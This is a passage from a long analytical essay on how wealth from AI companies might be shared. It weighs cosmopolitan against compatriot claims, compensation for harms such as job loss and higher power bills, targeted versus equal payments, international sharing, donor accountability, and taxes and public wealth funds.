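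If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and people in extreme poverty live on $2 a day while US residents live on $50,000 a year, the payments to the extreme poor do about 160 times as much good as the payments to all US residents. An American fund could do more good by paying only the 36 million or so Americans below the official poverty line. Each would get nearly $2,800, and if they live on $12,000 a year, the ratio falls to about 42. A donor who still puts poor Americans first must think that a gain to a compatriot matters more than about 42 times as much as an equal gain to a foreigner, or that duties to compatriots do not depend on the size of the gain.

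### The cosmopolitan case

Cosmopolitans hold that borders make no basic difference to what people owe one another. Singer's pond argument implies this, since a child's distance from the donor doesn't make the death less bad. In *One World* (2002), Singer grants that it often works well for each state to look after its own people, much as parents look after their own children. But he thinks this division of labor loses its justification when some states are far too poor to do their part.

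Charles Beitz built on Rawls's view that nobody deserves their natural talents. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argued that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field either. The case against keeping the oil is stronger, because talents are part of a person and oil is not. Since countries also trade and depend on one another, Beitz extended Rawls's difference principle to the whole world. Under that principle, the founder's $300 million of rent would go to the world's worst-off people, with no priority for Americans.

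In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give several arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. One is based on the lottery of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. Another is that people can't escape the rules of the world economy, which states enforce with sanctions. A third, based on human rights, is strongest where people lack food or medicine but no longer applies once they have them, while the lottery of birth argument applies as long as life chances differ. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also allow inventors a larger return than other people.

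Their conclusion is weaker than Singer's or Beitz's. If everyone is entitled to something significant, a fund could satisfy the principle in many ways, including by providing cheap access to AI products. The principle doesn't settle whether the farmer comes before the nurse.

Thomas Pogge argues that the poor have a claim based on harm as well as need. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) describe three links he sees between rich and poor: a shared history of colonialism and slavery, one stock of natural resources that rich countries and their companies largely exploit, and a single economic order that sustains the inequality. For example, international rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its minerals, which rewards coups and corrupt rulers. Pogge concludes that rich countries do wrong by imposing these rules, not just by failing to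 help. AI companies benefit from the same order when they buy chips made with minerals from poor countries.

Mathias Risse objects that the global order has also coincided with enormous falls in poverty. Pogge replies that the right comparison is with a fairer set of rules that was available, not with the past. That seems right in principle, but it makes the harm very hard to measure, so an AI company could accept Pogge's argument without knowing how much it owes. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate that poorer countries lost $242 trillion between 1990 and 2015 through unequal trade in resources and labor, thirty times what they received in aid. The estimate values their labor and materials at rich countries' prices, which poor countries might never have obtained under any rules.

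### The case for compatriots

John Rawls did not extend his difference principle across borders. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he accepted a duty to help societies that are too poor or badly organized to run just institutions, but the duty ends once they can. He imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrializes and saves while the other prefers a quieter life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it unacceptable to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, which had made its own choice.

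Rawls's argument is fair for countries that had a choice, as his second country did when it decided against factories. Malawi has never had the universities, electricity supply or tax revenue to build an AI industry. The argument would apply better to a rich European country that could have invested in AI and chose to spend the money on shorter working weeks.

David Miller defends special duties more directly in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He sees a nation as a community whose members share an identity and have built schools, courts and pensions together, so they owe one another more than they owe outsiders. But he also holds that everyone in the world has a claim to have their basic needs met, and that a country may not ignore this claim to benefit its own people. On this view, the nurse has priority over a foreigner who is also comfortable, but not obviously over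 the farmer.

The harder question is who has to act when governments leave people below the minimum. Miller thinks that justice requires each party to do only its fair share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that responsibility passes to whoever can help, which would include developers and their founders. On Miller's view, a founder who had paid a fair share could give the rest to a school in San Francisco without injustice, though helping the farmer would still be good.

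Tax relief also gives Americans a claim that doesn't depend on national feeling. A founder who sold $1 billion of shares that were almost all gain would owe up to about $238 million in federal tax, but would owe none of it if they gave the shares to charity instead. The US government therefore gives up as much as 24% of the gift's value. That supports spending some of the money in the United States, although Congress chose to give the same tax relief to American charities that work abroad.

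How much weight compatriots should get also depends on who is paying. Governments answer to their citizens, so they have the strongest special duties to them. The OpenAI Foundation has less reason to favor Americans, because it exists to make AI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

The main American proposals for public ownership send nothing abroad, though the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people. According to The Next Web, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Sanders bill would put half of the AI companies' stock into a national fund. At the valuation in The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake comes to about $125 for each US resident.

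### Showing and pricing harm

People harmed by AI can have a claim even if they are neither poor nor American. To act on that claim, a company or court would have to show that AI caused the loss, estimate its size, and explain why it calls for payment when losses from ordinary competition do not.

Displaced workers have the most difficulty proving that AI caused their harm. The head of the International Monetary Fund said in October that AI would augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40 percent of jobs, according to The Straits Times. That figure includes people who get a raise, so working in an occupation exposed to AI can't be enough to establish a claim. Employers' statements are poor evidence because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it cut jobs because of AI.

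The United States tried something similar for trade with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 helped workers whose layoffs the Labor Department could trace largely to imports. The program stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022. Officials could check import figures, but no equivalent record exists for AI, since a publisher buys the same AI subscription whether it replaces its translators or helps them work faster.

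Once the cause of a loss is clear, compensation is easier to calculate. If the German translator had fifteen years left to work, losing $35,000 a year would add up to $525,000, and $100 billion would compensate only about 190,000 people with losses that large. Wage insurance is cheaper. The trade program paid some older workers half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

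A scheme could also insure everyone against a sudden fall in wages, whatever the cause. Workers would then not need to prove that AI played a part, and a translator who lost income to AI would not be treated better than a factory worker who lost just as much to a foreign competitor. This seems the best approach, but it changes the basis of the translator's claim from harm by AI to membership in a society that insures its workers, much as Dworkin proposed for bad luck in general. A translator in a country without such a scheme would get nothing.

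For people whose work trained the models, the link to AI is easy to establish, because a developer's records can show whether it copied a particular book. The amount they are owed depends on how the loss is measured. Anthropic's settlement of about $3,000 a book was for pirated copies, not for training. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year license to train an AI model, which is closer to what permission would have cost. Lost sales would give different amounts, since a novelist whose readers stayed loyal has lost only the license fee, while a stock illustrator may have lost a career. Under either measure, the payments would go mainly to people who have published a lot, and the Malawian farmer would receive almost nothing.

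Communities near data centers have the clearest case. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the electricity market that serves Ohio, calculated that the market's 2024 auction for reserve capacity would have cost $9.3 billion less, a reduction of nearly two thirds, without existing and planned data centers. If data centers caused two thirds of a $27 rise in a family's monthly bill, the family would have a claim to $18 a month, or $216 a year. Regulators can also prevent the loss. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Noise and diesel fumes are harder to price, though economists can estimate the harm by comparing house prices near the site with prices elsewhere.

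Contract workers in poor countries could also bring a well-documented claim. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse. Payroll records would show who worked and for how long. If fair pay was $6 an hour, someone who worked 1,000 hours at $2 was underpaid by $4,000, not counting any lasting distress. That is about fifteen years' income for the farmer.

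Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that exposure to risk might also justify payment, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose people would on average want $1,000 to accept a one in a thousand chance of dying. If AI imposed that risk on everyone alive, compensation would total $8.2 trillion, more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together. At the same rate, a one in a million risk would require a dollar each. If the risk is anywhere near the higher figure, developers can't pay for it and should reduce it.

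Payments that compensate people for higher electricity bills or underpaid labor should count as business costs, not donations. A factory that poisons a well and then pays for clean water has given nothing away. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's stock grants and Anthropic's public fund are band-aids* similarly complains that executives are offering cash instead of dealing with job losses and data centers. The complaint is fair if the cash replaces efforts to fix those problems, but less fair for gifts to people whom AI has never affected.

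### Equal payments or targeted ones

Once a fund has chosen its population, it still has to decide whether to pay everyone in it or only the neediest. Suppose a fund has $100 million for a region of one million people, 400,000 of them poor. It could use a test based on housing and possessions that costs a tenth of the money, misses three in ten of the poor and wrongly includes one in five of the others.

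| Method | Each recipient gets | Poor people paid | Poor people missed | Money reaching the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to all | $100 | 400,000 | 0 | $40 million |
| Test with errors | $225 | 280,000 | 120,000 | $63 million |
| Perfect information | $250 | 400,000 | 0 | $100 million |

The poor get more money in total under the imperfect test than under equal payments, but 120,000 of them get nothing. If the poor live on $300 a year and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the test still does more good for the poor as a group unless it misses nearly half of them. Someone who cares most about the worst off might still prefer equal payments, since the test may miss the very poorest.

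Studies disagree on whether targeting the poor works better than paying everyone equally. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2018) tested targeting methods on surveys from nine African countries. The usual tests excluded many people who were not poor but missed many who were, and equal payments reduced poverty about as well. Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken (2018) found that targeted payments did considerably more good than equal ones in Indonesia and Peru. The results probably differ partly because targeting saves little where most people are poor and a lot where few are. A fund could therefore choose the poorest regions and pay everyone there equally.

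Who should receive the money depends on the reason for paying it. Payments for need should go to the neediest, and compensation should follow losses. Equal payments fit best with the idea that people own something in common. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed paying everyone £15 at the age of 21, rich or poor, because private ownership had taken away their natural share of the land. The argument for an equal AI dividend is similar, but the common property is inherited knowledge.

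Elon Musk's gift comes close to Paine's plan. After recommending that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public, he promised a SpaceX share to every child in the United States. SpaceX now includes xAI, so the children would own a small part of an AI developer. SpaceX has since said that it will put one new share into every active Trump Account, a government-backed savings account for children, and Musk will add another. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) puts the gift at nearly $18 billion, or about $255 a child, if all of the roughly 70 million accounts qualify.

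The gift is simple, but it excludes all adults, as well as children without a Social Security number. SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts that no parent has claimed count as active. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the child's account matures, whichever comes first, so the gift won't help a parent who has just lost a job.

Musk owns about 45 percent of SpaceX, so issuing the new shares also costs the other owners nearly $5 billion. His own matching shares are only about 1 percent of his SpaceX stock, compared with the 80 percent that Anthropic's founders have pledged, although he says he will give another share every year. GiveDirectly passes on 85 percent of what it receives and pays $1,100 a household, so the same $18 billion would reach about 14 million families in extreme poverty. That is far more than the charity could handle yet.

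Other donors to the same accounts have aimed at poorer children. Michael and Susan Dell are giving $250 each to 25 million children in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000, which excludes only the richest places. The first gifts from SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband are mainly for children aged 11 to 17 in ZIP codes where the median family income is at most $57,000, according to Outlook India's *Elon Musk To Give Two SpaceX Shares To Every US Child*. An address is easy to check, but this limit can exclude a cleaner's child in a ZIP code at $58,000 and include a dentist's child in one at $56,000.

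Anthropic has been much vaguer. According to Hürriyet Daily News, it said that its Public Benefit Fund might explore "direct distributions to specific populations", and it cited AI's effects on the labor market as a problem where "bolder approaches may be needed". Business Today noted that it had published no eligibility rules or timetable. The labor market example suggests payments for harm, though "specific populations" could equally include families in extreme poverty. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its $70 billion each year, it could give $17,500 to each of 200,000 displaced workers, half of what the German translator loses. If Anthropic's own products had displaced them, much of this money would be compensation.

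Such a fund is far too small to pay for a universal basic income. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a basic income, which governments could finance by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. Anthropic's entire value at the offer price would cover less than six months of payments.

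### Sharing between countries

Malawi can't tax AI companies that have no business there, so it would depend on other countries to share. The US has most of the leading companies, and China has most of the rest. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that countries with AI companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

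Resources such as computing power would help a country that wants to avoid depending on foreign AI systems, but would do little for one with an unreliable electricity supply and few engineers. Dennis and colleagues think most people won't need their own country's models to benefit from AI. Access to models built elsewhere is more useful. At January 2025 prices, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Free models already reach most of the world, so for many people the main obstacle is a lack of electricity, internet access or a device.

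Money is the most flexible option, because people can spend it on food or school fees as well as on AI. Rich governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends across borders. Its income would rise when the companies did well, which is also when workers would lose most.

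The fund would then have to choose whether to pay individuals or governments. Payments to individuals bypass corrupt officials, but outsiders would decide how to allocate large sums inside another country. Payments through governments respect their authority but may never reach the farmer. Pogge's point about rulers who sell their country's minerals applies here, since a large AI transfer could also enrich whoever holds power.

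The United Nations is focusing on building AI capacity rather than distributing cash. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future*. The Assembly's president called it "crystal clear" that the fund would be created but gave no amounts. Governments seem to want this more than other groups do. In the written consultation before the UN's first AI dialogue, only governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

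Other proposals treat sharing as a bargain. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer money or monitored access to its best models to win international agreements on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing technology as a way to draw countries that are not at the forefront into a safety treaty. It also describes a system that would require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use such offers to pressure weaker ones.

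Sharing AI's benefits in exchange for safety commitments does least for countries with little to offer. The United Arab Emirates, whose companies are trying to build advanced models, could ask a high price for joining a safety treaty. Malawi can't build a dangerous model, so its signature is worth little to Washington or Beijing. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise emphasize how much US-Chinese rivalry shapes where the benefits go. If people in Malawi are to receive anything, it will probably have to be because they need it.

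Private donors may be quicker than treaties. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* assumes that half of the new AI donors care about global development and give it 30 percent of their donations. If the new donors gave $50 billion a year in total, $7.5 billion would go to global development, two thirds of it for sub-Saharan Africa. That $5 billion would nearly double foreign philanthropy there but come to only about $4 a person. Governments gave the region about $68 billion in aid in 2020, so a cut of just over 7 percent would cancel out the new gifts.

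## Who should decide where the money goes?

Even if the new donors send $5 billion a year to sub-Saharan Africa, nobody there will have chosen them or be able to vote them out. If Anthropic's seven co-founders spent a tenth of their pledges each year, they would give away about $11 billion, nearly as much as the governments of all low-income countries spend on health.

Good choices by the donors wouldn't fully answer this objection. If the seven spent every dollar as a prioritarian would, their clinics would save many lives, but only while they stayed prioritarians. If they decided to fund opera instead, the clinics would close and the patients would have nobody to appeal to. Similarly, people who live under a wise king may have excellent laws but no say in them.

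Philosophers disagree about why it is bad for donors to hold unaccountable power. Some think it is bad only because such power tends to produce bad decisions, so a donor can answer them with a good record. Others think people are entitled to a say in decisions that shape their lives, even if someone else would decide well for them.

### Reich's objection and Berger's reply

Taxpayers help pay for large gifts, and Rob Reich thinks this entitles them to ask what they get in return. Alexander Berger, who debated him in Asterisk, agrees that the subsidy is large and puts it at nearly two dollars of public money for every dollar a donor in the top tax bracket gives up.

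The subsidy is smaller for an Anthropic co-founder, about a quarter of the gift. Donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 percent of their income each year. A founder who gives away $16 billion has far too little income to use the whole deduction, so most of the tax relief comes from not paying tax on the capital gain. If the subsidy were the only problem, the founder could claim the right to decide where the rest of the money goes.

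Reich's objection to philanthropists' power would still apply if Congress abolished the subsidy. He says Bill Gates watched a documentary about a foreign social studies curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to try it in American schools. Reich also has ideas about education when he exercises, but school systems don't test them.

He would keep large-scale giving, and in *Just Giving* (2018) he defended foundations as a source of money for long experiments that businesses and elected politicians avoid. A donor whose experiment works should then ask the public to decide, through its legislature, whether to pay for it on a large scale. The OpenAI Foundation's grants for medical data fit this role well, because a government health agency could take over a useful database. A donor who pays for a service indefinitely without asking the public to adopt it doesn't fit the role.

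Berger came to philanthropy after meeting Peter Singer in college, and his first job was advising people who gave away hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billion-dollar gift the same way, as people spending their own money on their idea of a better world. He thinks requiring a public justification for it is "not liberal enough".

His other argument extends his point about malaria vaccines to everyone whom democracies neglect because they can't vote. People who would move to a city if it allowed more homes can't vote in its council elections, and farm animals can't vote anywhere. In the American budget, for example, foreign aid has usually been about 1 percent of spending. If Congress took the $47 billion a year that AI donors might give and spent it in the usual proportions, about $0.5 billion would go to foreign aid, compared with nearly $16 billion if the donors gave the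 money themselves and sent a third to global development, as the Center for Global Development optimistically assumes.

The argument about malaria seems much stronger than the one about liberty. Small campaign donations are plainly a form of expression, but many democracies limit donations because large ones buy influence over other people. The same reasoning applies to a donor who redesigns a school system. Reich concedes that no world government exists to authorize gifts abroad, and he calls humanitarian giving a worthy "Band-Aid" where politics has failed.

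But malaria victims have governments of their own, even if they can't vote in America. When Ugandan officials shut down GiveDirectly's program, they were exercising the kind of control that Reich wants the public to have, but they acted on a false rumor and hurt very poor people.

### Can donors choose what they owe?

In *Reparative Justice and the Moral Limits of Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016), the philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that most large donors are paying a debt rather than making a gift. In her view, rich people have profited from unjust institutions, including states that tax too little and provide too little, so they owe much of what they give away to people who should have had it already. She concludes that donors should put aside their own preferences about where the money goes, just as someone who owes a neighbor $500 can't pay the debt by sending $500 to an opera house.

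How much of an AI fortune this covers depends on what just institutions would have collected. If they would have taken 60 percent of a co-founder's $20 billion, then $12 billion of the $16 billion pledge is repayment, and the founder is free to direct only the other $4 billion. If they would have taken all the economic rent, cautiously estimated earlier at $18 billion, the whole pledge is repayment and falls $2 billion short.

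Cordelli's argument doesn't require founders to have done anything wrong, so it doesn't help them to reply that Congress sets taxes and they didn't design the system. A person who receives stolen goods in good faith still has to return them. It is harder to identify who is owed the money. If the debt consists of taxes that the United States should have collected, most of it is owed to Americans, and the founder may have no right to spend it on malaria. If Thomas Pogge is right that the global economy wrongs the poor, much of it is owed to people like the Malawian farmer. Cordelli's view is clearer that the money shouldn't fund a museum wing than it is about who should get it.

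In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), Theodore Lechterman argues that citizens of a democracy should shape their common life together, and that donors who take over public decisions weaken this shared control even when they choose well. Which dangers from AI a society should prepare for is plainly a public decision, yet the OpenAI Foundation will make part of it through its grants for AI resilience. If its private testing programs made Congress see less need for public inspectors, voters would lose some control without being consulted.

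Judged by Lechterman's concern alone, an opera house would be a less troubling gift than a network of clinics because it takes over fewer public decisions, even though the clinics do far more good. The concern is a better guide to how donors should work, for example by paying for staff in a public health ministry, than to which causes they should pick.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that gifts can place donors above the people they help, especially when donors attach conditions because they think they know better. Anthropic's free credits for nonprofits are an example, since the recipients can spend them only on Anthropic's product. Cash is much better in this respect, but if Anthropic's fund paid cash to displaced workers, it would still decide who counted as displaced and could stop the payments at any time. Workers with a legal right to unemployment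 insurance don't depend on a donor's goodwill.

### How the main bodies are governed

| Body | Who decides | Required yearly payout | What it must publish | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | None | No accounts of its own | Anthropic's larger stockholders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | None | A yearly tax return | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
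| Co-founders' pledges | Each founder | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| Typical US private foundation | Its own board | About 5 percent | A yearly tax return | Tax authorities and its state's attorney general |

Anthropic's board controls the fund, and the public has almost no influence over the board. Under the share structure in Anthropic's S-1 filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees also chose their own successors. The co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. So the investors who bought stock in November can't elect any director unless the founders agree.

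The trust makes the board less dependent on the founders. But Anthropic designed it to keep an AI company to its mission, and asks for trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The people who might receive the fund's money have no part in choosing the trustees.

In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says the drawback of setting up the fund as a limited liability company is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. Reich's complaint about subsidies therefore doesn't yet apply to the fund, but his complaint about power does.

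Anthropic has promised a public-benefit report and more details of the fund's governance, as Business Today noted in October. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report to stockholders on their purpose at least every two years. Stockholders can sue if directors ignore that purpose, but in a listed company they need about $2 million of shares to do so, and people without shares, such as a translator displaced by AI, can't sue.

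The experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. One such test would come if the share price passes the fund's first step, because the board will then have to decide whether to add the extra shares at the other stockholders' expense.

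The OpenAI Foundation has more outside supervision. Its public tax returns show that it granted about $41 million in 2025. Voters in Delaware and California elect the attorneys general who oversee its assets. During the restructuring, more than 50 California nonprofits urged their attorney general to protect those assets. Attorneys general can stop a charity from breaking the law, but they have little power over foolish grants that are legal.

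The OpenAI Foundation also controls the company whose shares it holds, and nearly all its directors sit on both boards. They have good reason to sell some of the shares, because most of the charity's wealth is in that one stock, but as directors of the company they may not want a large sale just before its planned stock market listing.

Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually have to become a private foundation. It would then face the 5 percent payout rule and a rule that generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The foundation has 26 percent, so the change could force it to sell shares or weaken its control of OpenAI.

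### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, OpenAI asked a group of outsiders how its nonprofit should use its resources. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, led the group, which included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. The group heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders.

A July 2025 report said AI was too consequential for a corporation alone to govern and urged OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. It also said that communities already feeling the effects of AI should have a say in how companies develop it and use data about those communities. OpenAI was not required to follow these recommendations.

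The nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI had announced that in May, before the commission reported. The clearest result of the commission's report was a $50 million program for community organizations. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) opened it to applications in three areas: AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Taylor expected the nonprofit's stake to exceed $100 billion, so the program came to about 0.05 percent of that. The commission changed where some money went, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have given communities any formal vote over the foundation's grants or the company's models, which was the more ambitious part of the commission's advice.

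### Citizens' panels

A donor can let other people decide where the money goes. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked 50 strangers to distribute €25 million of her inheritance. Her team invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents and picked a group that roughly matched the population. The members met over six weekends, heard from experts, and divided the money among 77 organizations.

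An AI fund could copy this at little cost. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5 percent a year, a $10 million panel would use less than a third of one percent of one year's payout. Anthropic also has some experience consulting the public. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow.

The population from which the panel is drawn would matter most. A panel of 100 Americans would include nobody from Malawi and would probably favor American causes. A panel of 100 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about ten people in extreme poverty and four Americans. A global panel is the only arrangement discussed here that would give malaria victims and people like them a regular share of the decision.

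Panels have weaknesses too. Nobody elects the members, so nobody can remove them, and a company that runs the panel can steer it by choosing the experts and the options. A panel is also poorly suited to comparing hundreds of grants, so it could sensibly decide how much goes to health, AI risk and displaced workers, then leave the individual grants to specialists.

### Taxes and public wealth funds

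Taxing AI would let elected politicians decide where the money goes. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for such taxes: to make companies pay for harm they cause, to share costs and gains more evenly, and to fund the inspectors who oversee the industry. They also note that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. A tax bill would still need the president's signature.

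Like the Windfall Clause, a tax on profits would collect nothing from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are losing money. An extra ten percentage points of tax on Alphabet's 2025 profit would raise around $16 billion. To collect from gains in share value, a government would have to tax capital gains or take shares.

Several American politicians want to do something like this, but Congress has not passed any of their proposals:

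- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would collect half of the large AI companies' stock as a one-time tax.
- Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which technology companies would pay into and which would support workers, infrastructure and the environment.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centers' energy use.

If Sanders's bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to introduce it again. Some states have moved faster. Virginia lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, and Ohio and Utah have limited their tax breaks for data centers or attached conditions to them.

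Industry leaders also favor some form of public ownership. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year to a fund that would pay all adult citizens. At that rate, it would take about two years for the public to own as much of Anthropic as the company's own fund does. After 12 years the public would own 26 percent, the same share that the OpenAI Foundation holds of OpenAI. OpenAI's newer proposal, the Public Wealth Fund, would also send its returns directly to people, but OpenAI has left most of the details open.

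Owning shares doesn't always bring control. If the government took half of each class of Anthropic's ordinary stock, it would have roughly a quarter of the general votes, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. Sanders would need to rewrite the company's voting rules to give the public real power over it. That would also add to the worry that a government that profits from AI companies will regulate them gently.

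Alaska shows how such a fund can work and how politicians can cut its payments. The state has saved part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid every eligible resident an equal dividend since 1982. Residents don't have to prove need or please a donor. But since 2016 the state's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would give, to cover other spending, though voters can vote them out for it.

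From Berger's point of view, a national fund has a larger defect, since the Malawian farmer would have no share in it.

### Predistribution

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue against waiting for the fortunes to grow and taxing them later. They prefer predistribution, which means spreading ownership, skills and access to technology before inequality grows. They fear that by the time a country needs heavy redistribution, the owners of AI may be too powerful to tax.

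They draw on John Rawls, who preferred a "property-owning democracy", where many people own productive assets, to a welfare state that leaves ownership concentrated and pays benefits to everyone else. Their best American example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education, home loans and business loans. For AI, they suggest providing internet and electricity in poor regions, making models cheaper to use there, and creating a national fund of AI shares. Companies could contribute equity in proportion to their use of publicly funded research, or in exchange for something they want. For example, a trucking company might hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and some of those shares would go to the drivers it replaced.

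Predistribution still requires someone to decide who gets what. Local officials and banks ran much of the GI Bill program, and they shut many Black veterans out of the loans and colleges. Whoever hands out the first shares, computers or school places has considerable power, although people who get lasting assets depend on the distributor only once.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning's objection to windfall clauses rests partly on an arithmetic mistake. They write that, under the brackets O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a company with profits of 10 percent of world output would donate about 1.81 percent of those profits. The donation would be 1.81 percent of world output, which is 18 percent of the profits. Their point about timing doesn't depend on this figure. By the time a company earned a tenth of the world's income, it might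 refuse to pay, and they doubt that governments would let one grow so large. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at under 2 percent of the American economy.

### Which policies reduce inequality most?

Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals in September 2026 and ranked shared ownership first. Under this proposal, which they call universal basic capital, everyone receives a right to part of the income from the country's capital. The table gives their results for an economy that AI has fully automated. The pattern is the same if AI takes over only some essential tasks. Revenue from all the taxes and permits pays for a universal basic income.

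| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Falls, less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Falls, less reliably |
| Tax on AI use, charged by the token | Unchanged | Unchanged |

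Suppose a country has 100 people, and one of them owns capital that earns $1 million a year. If the state taxes that income at 50 percent and divides the proceeds equally, the owner ends up with $505,000 and everyone else with $5,000. If the state instead divides half the capital equally among all 100, the incomes are the same. But under the tax, a new government could cut the other 99 people's income to $1,000 each by lowering the rate to 10 percent. If they owned the capital, the government would have to take their property to do the same, which is usually harder. Growiec and colleagues suspect that under a tax, rich owners would also hide income or lobby against the payments.

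They find that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps more than a capital tax would, but that it fails later because AI software becomes abundant while computers and robots stay scarce. They also find that a basic income changes inequality only if the way it is funded does. This result depends partly on how they measure inequality. If one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, giving each $12,000 leaves the gap at $90,000, but it cuts the ratio between them from ten to about five and more than doubles the poorer person's income.

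Their ranking comes from a simple model with no estimates of size, so it can't show whether a small capital fund beats a large capital tax. It also holds only if people can't sell or accumulate their shares, because otherwise the shares would end up with the rich again. This condition weakens the case for shared ownership as freedom, since a family that can't sell its share can't use it to pay for an operation or start a business, which is much of what Huang and Manning want ownership to make possible. By this standard, the SpaceX shares that Elon Musk has promised to American children would reduce inequality only for a while, since families will eventually be able to sell them.

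If Growiec and colleagues are right about the long run, shares in Anthropic and OpenAI may also be the wrong thing to distribute. Both companies mainly sell software, and other companies own most of the chips and data centers they use. A public fund that held only AI developers could end up owning the part of the industry whose income shrinks. If the fund also held chipmakers, cloud providers and robot manufacturers, its managers would not have to guess which part that will be.
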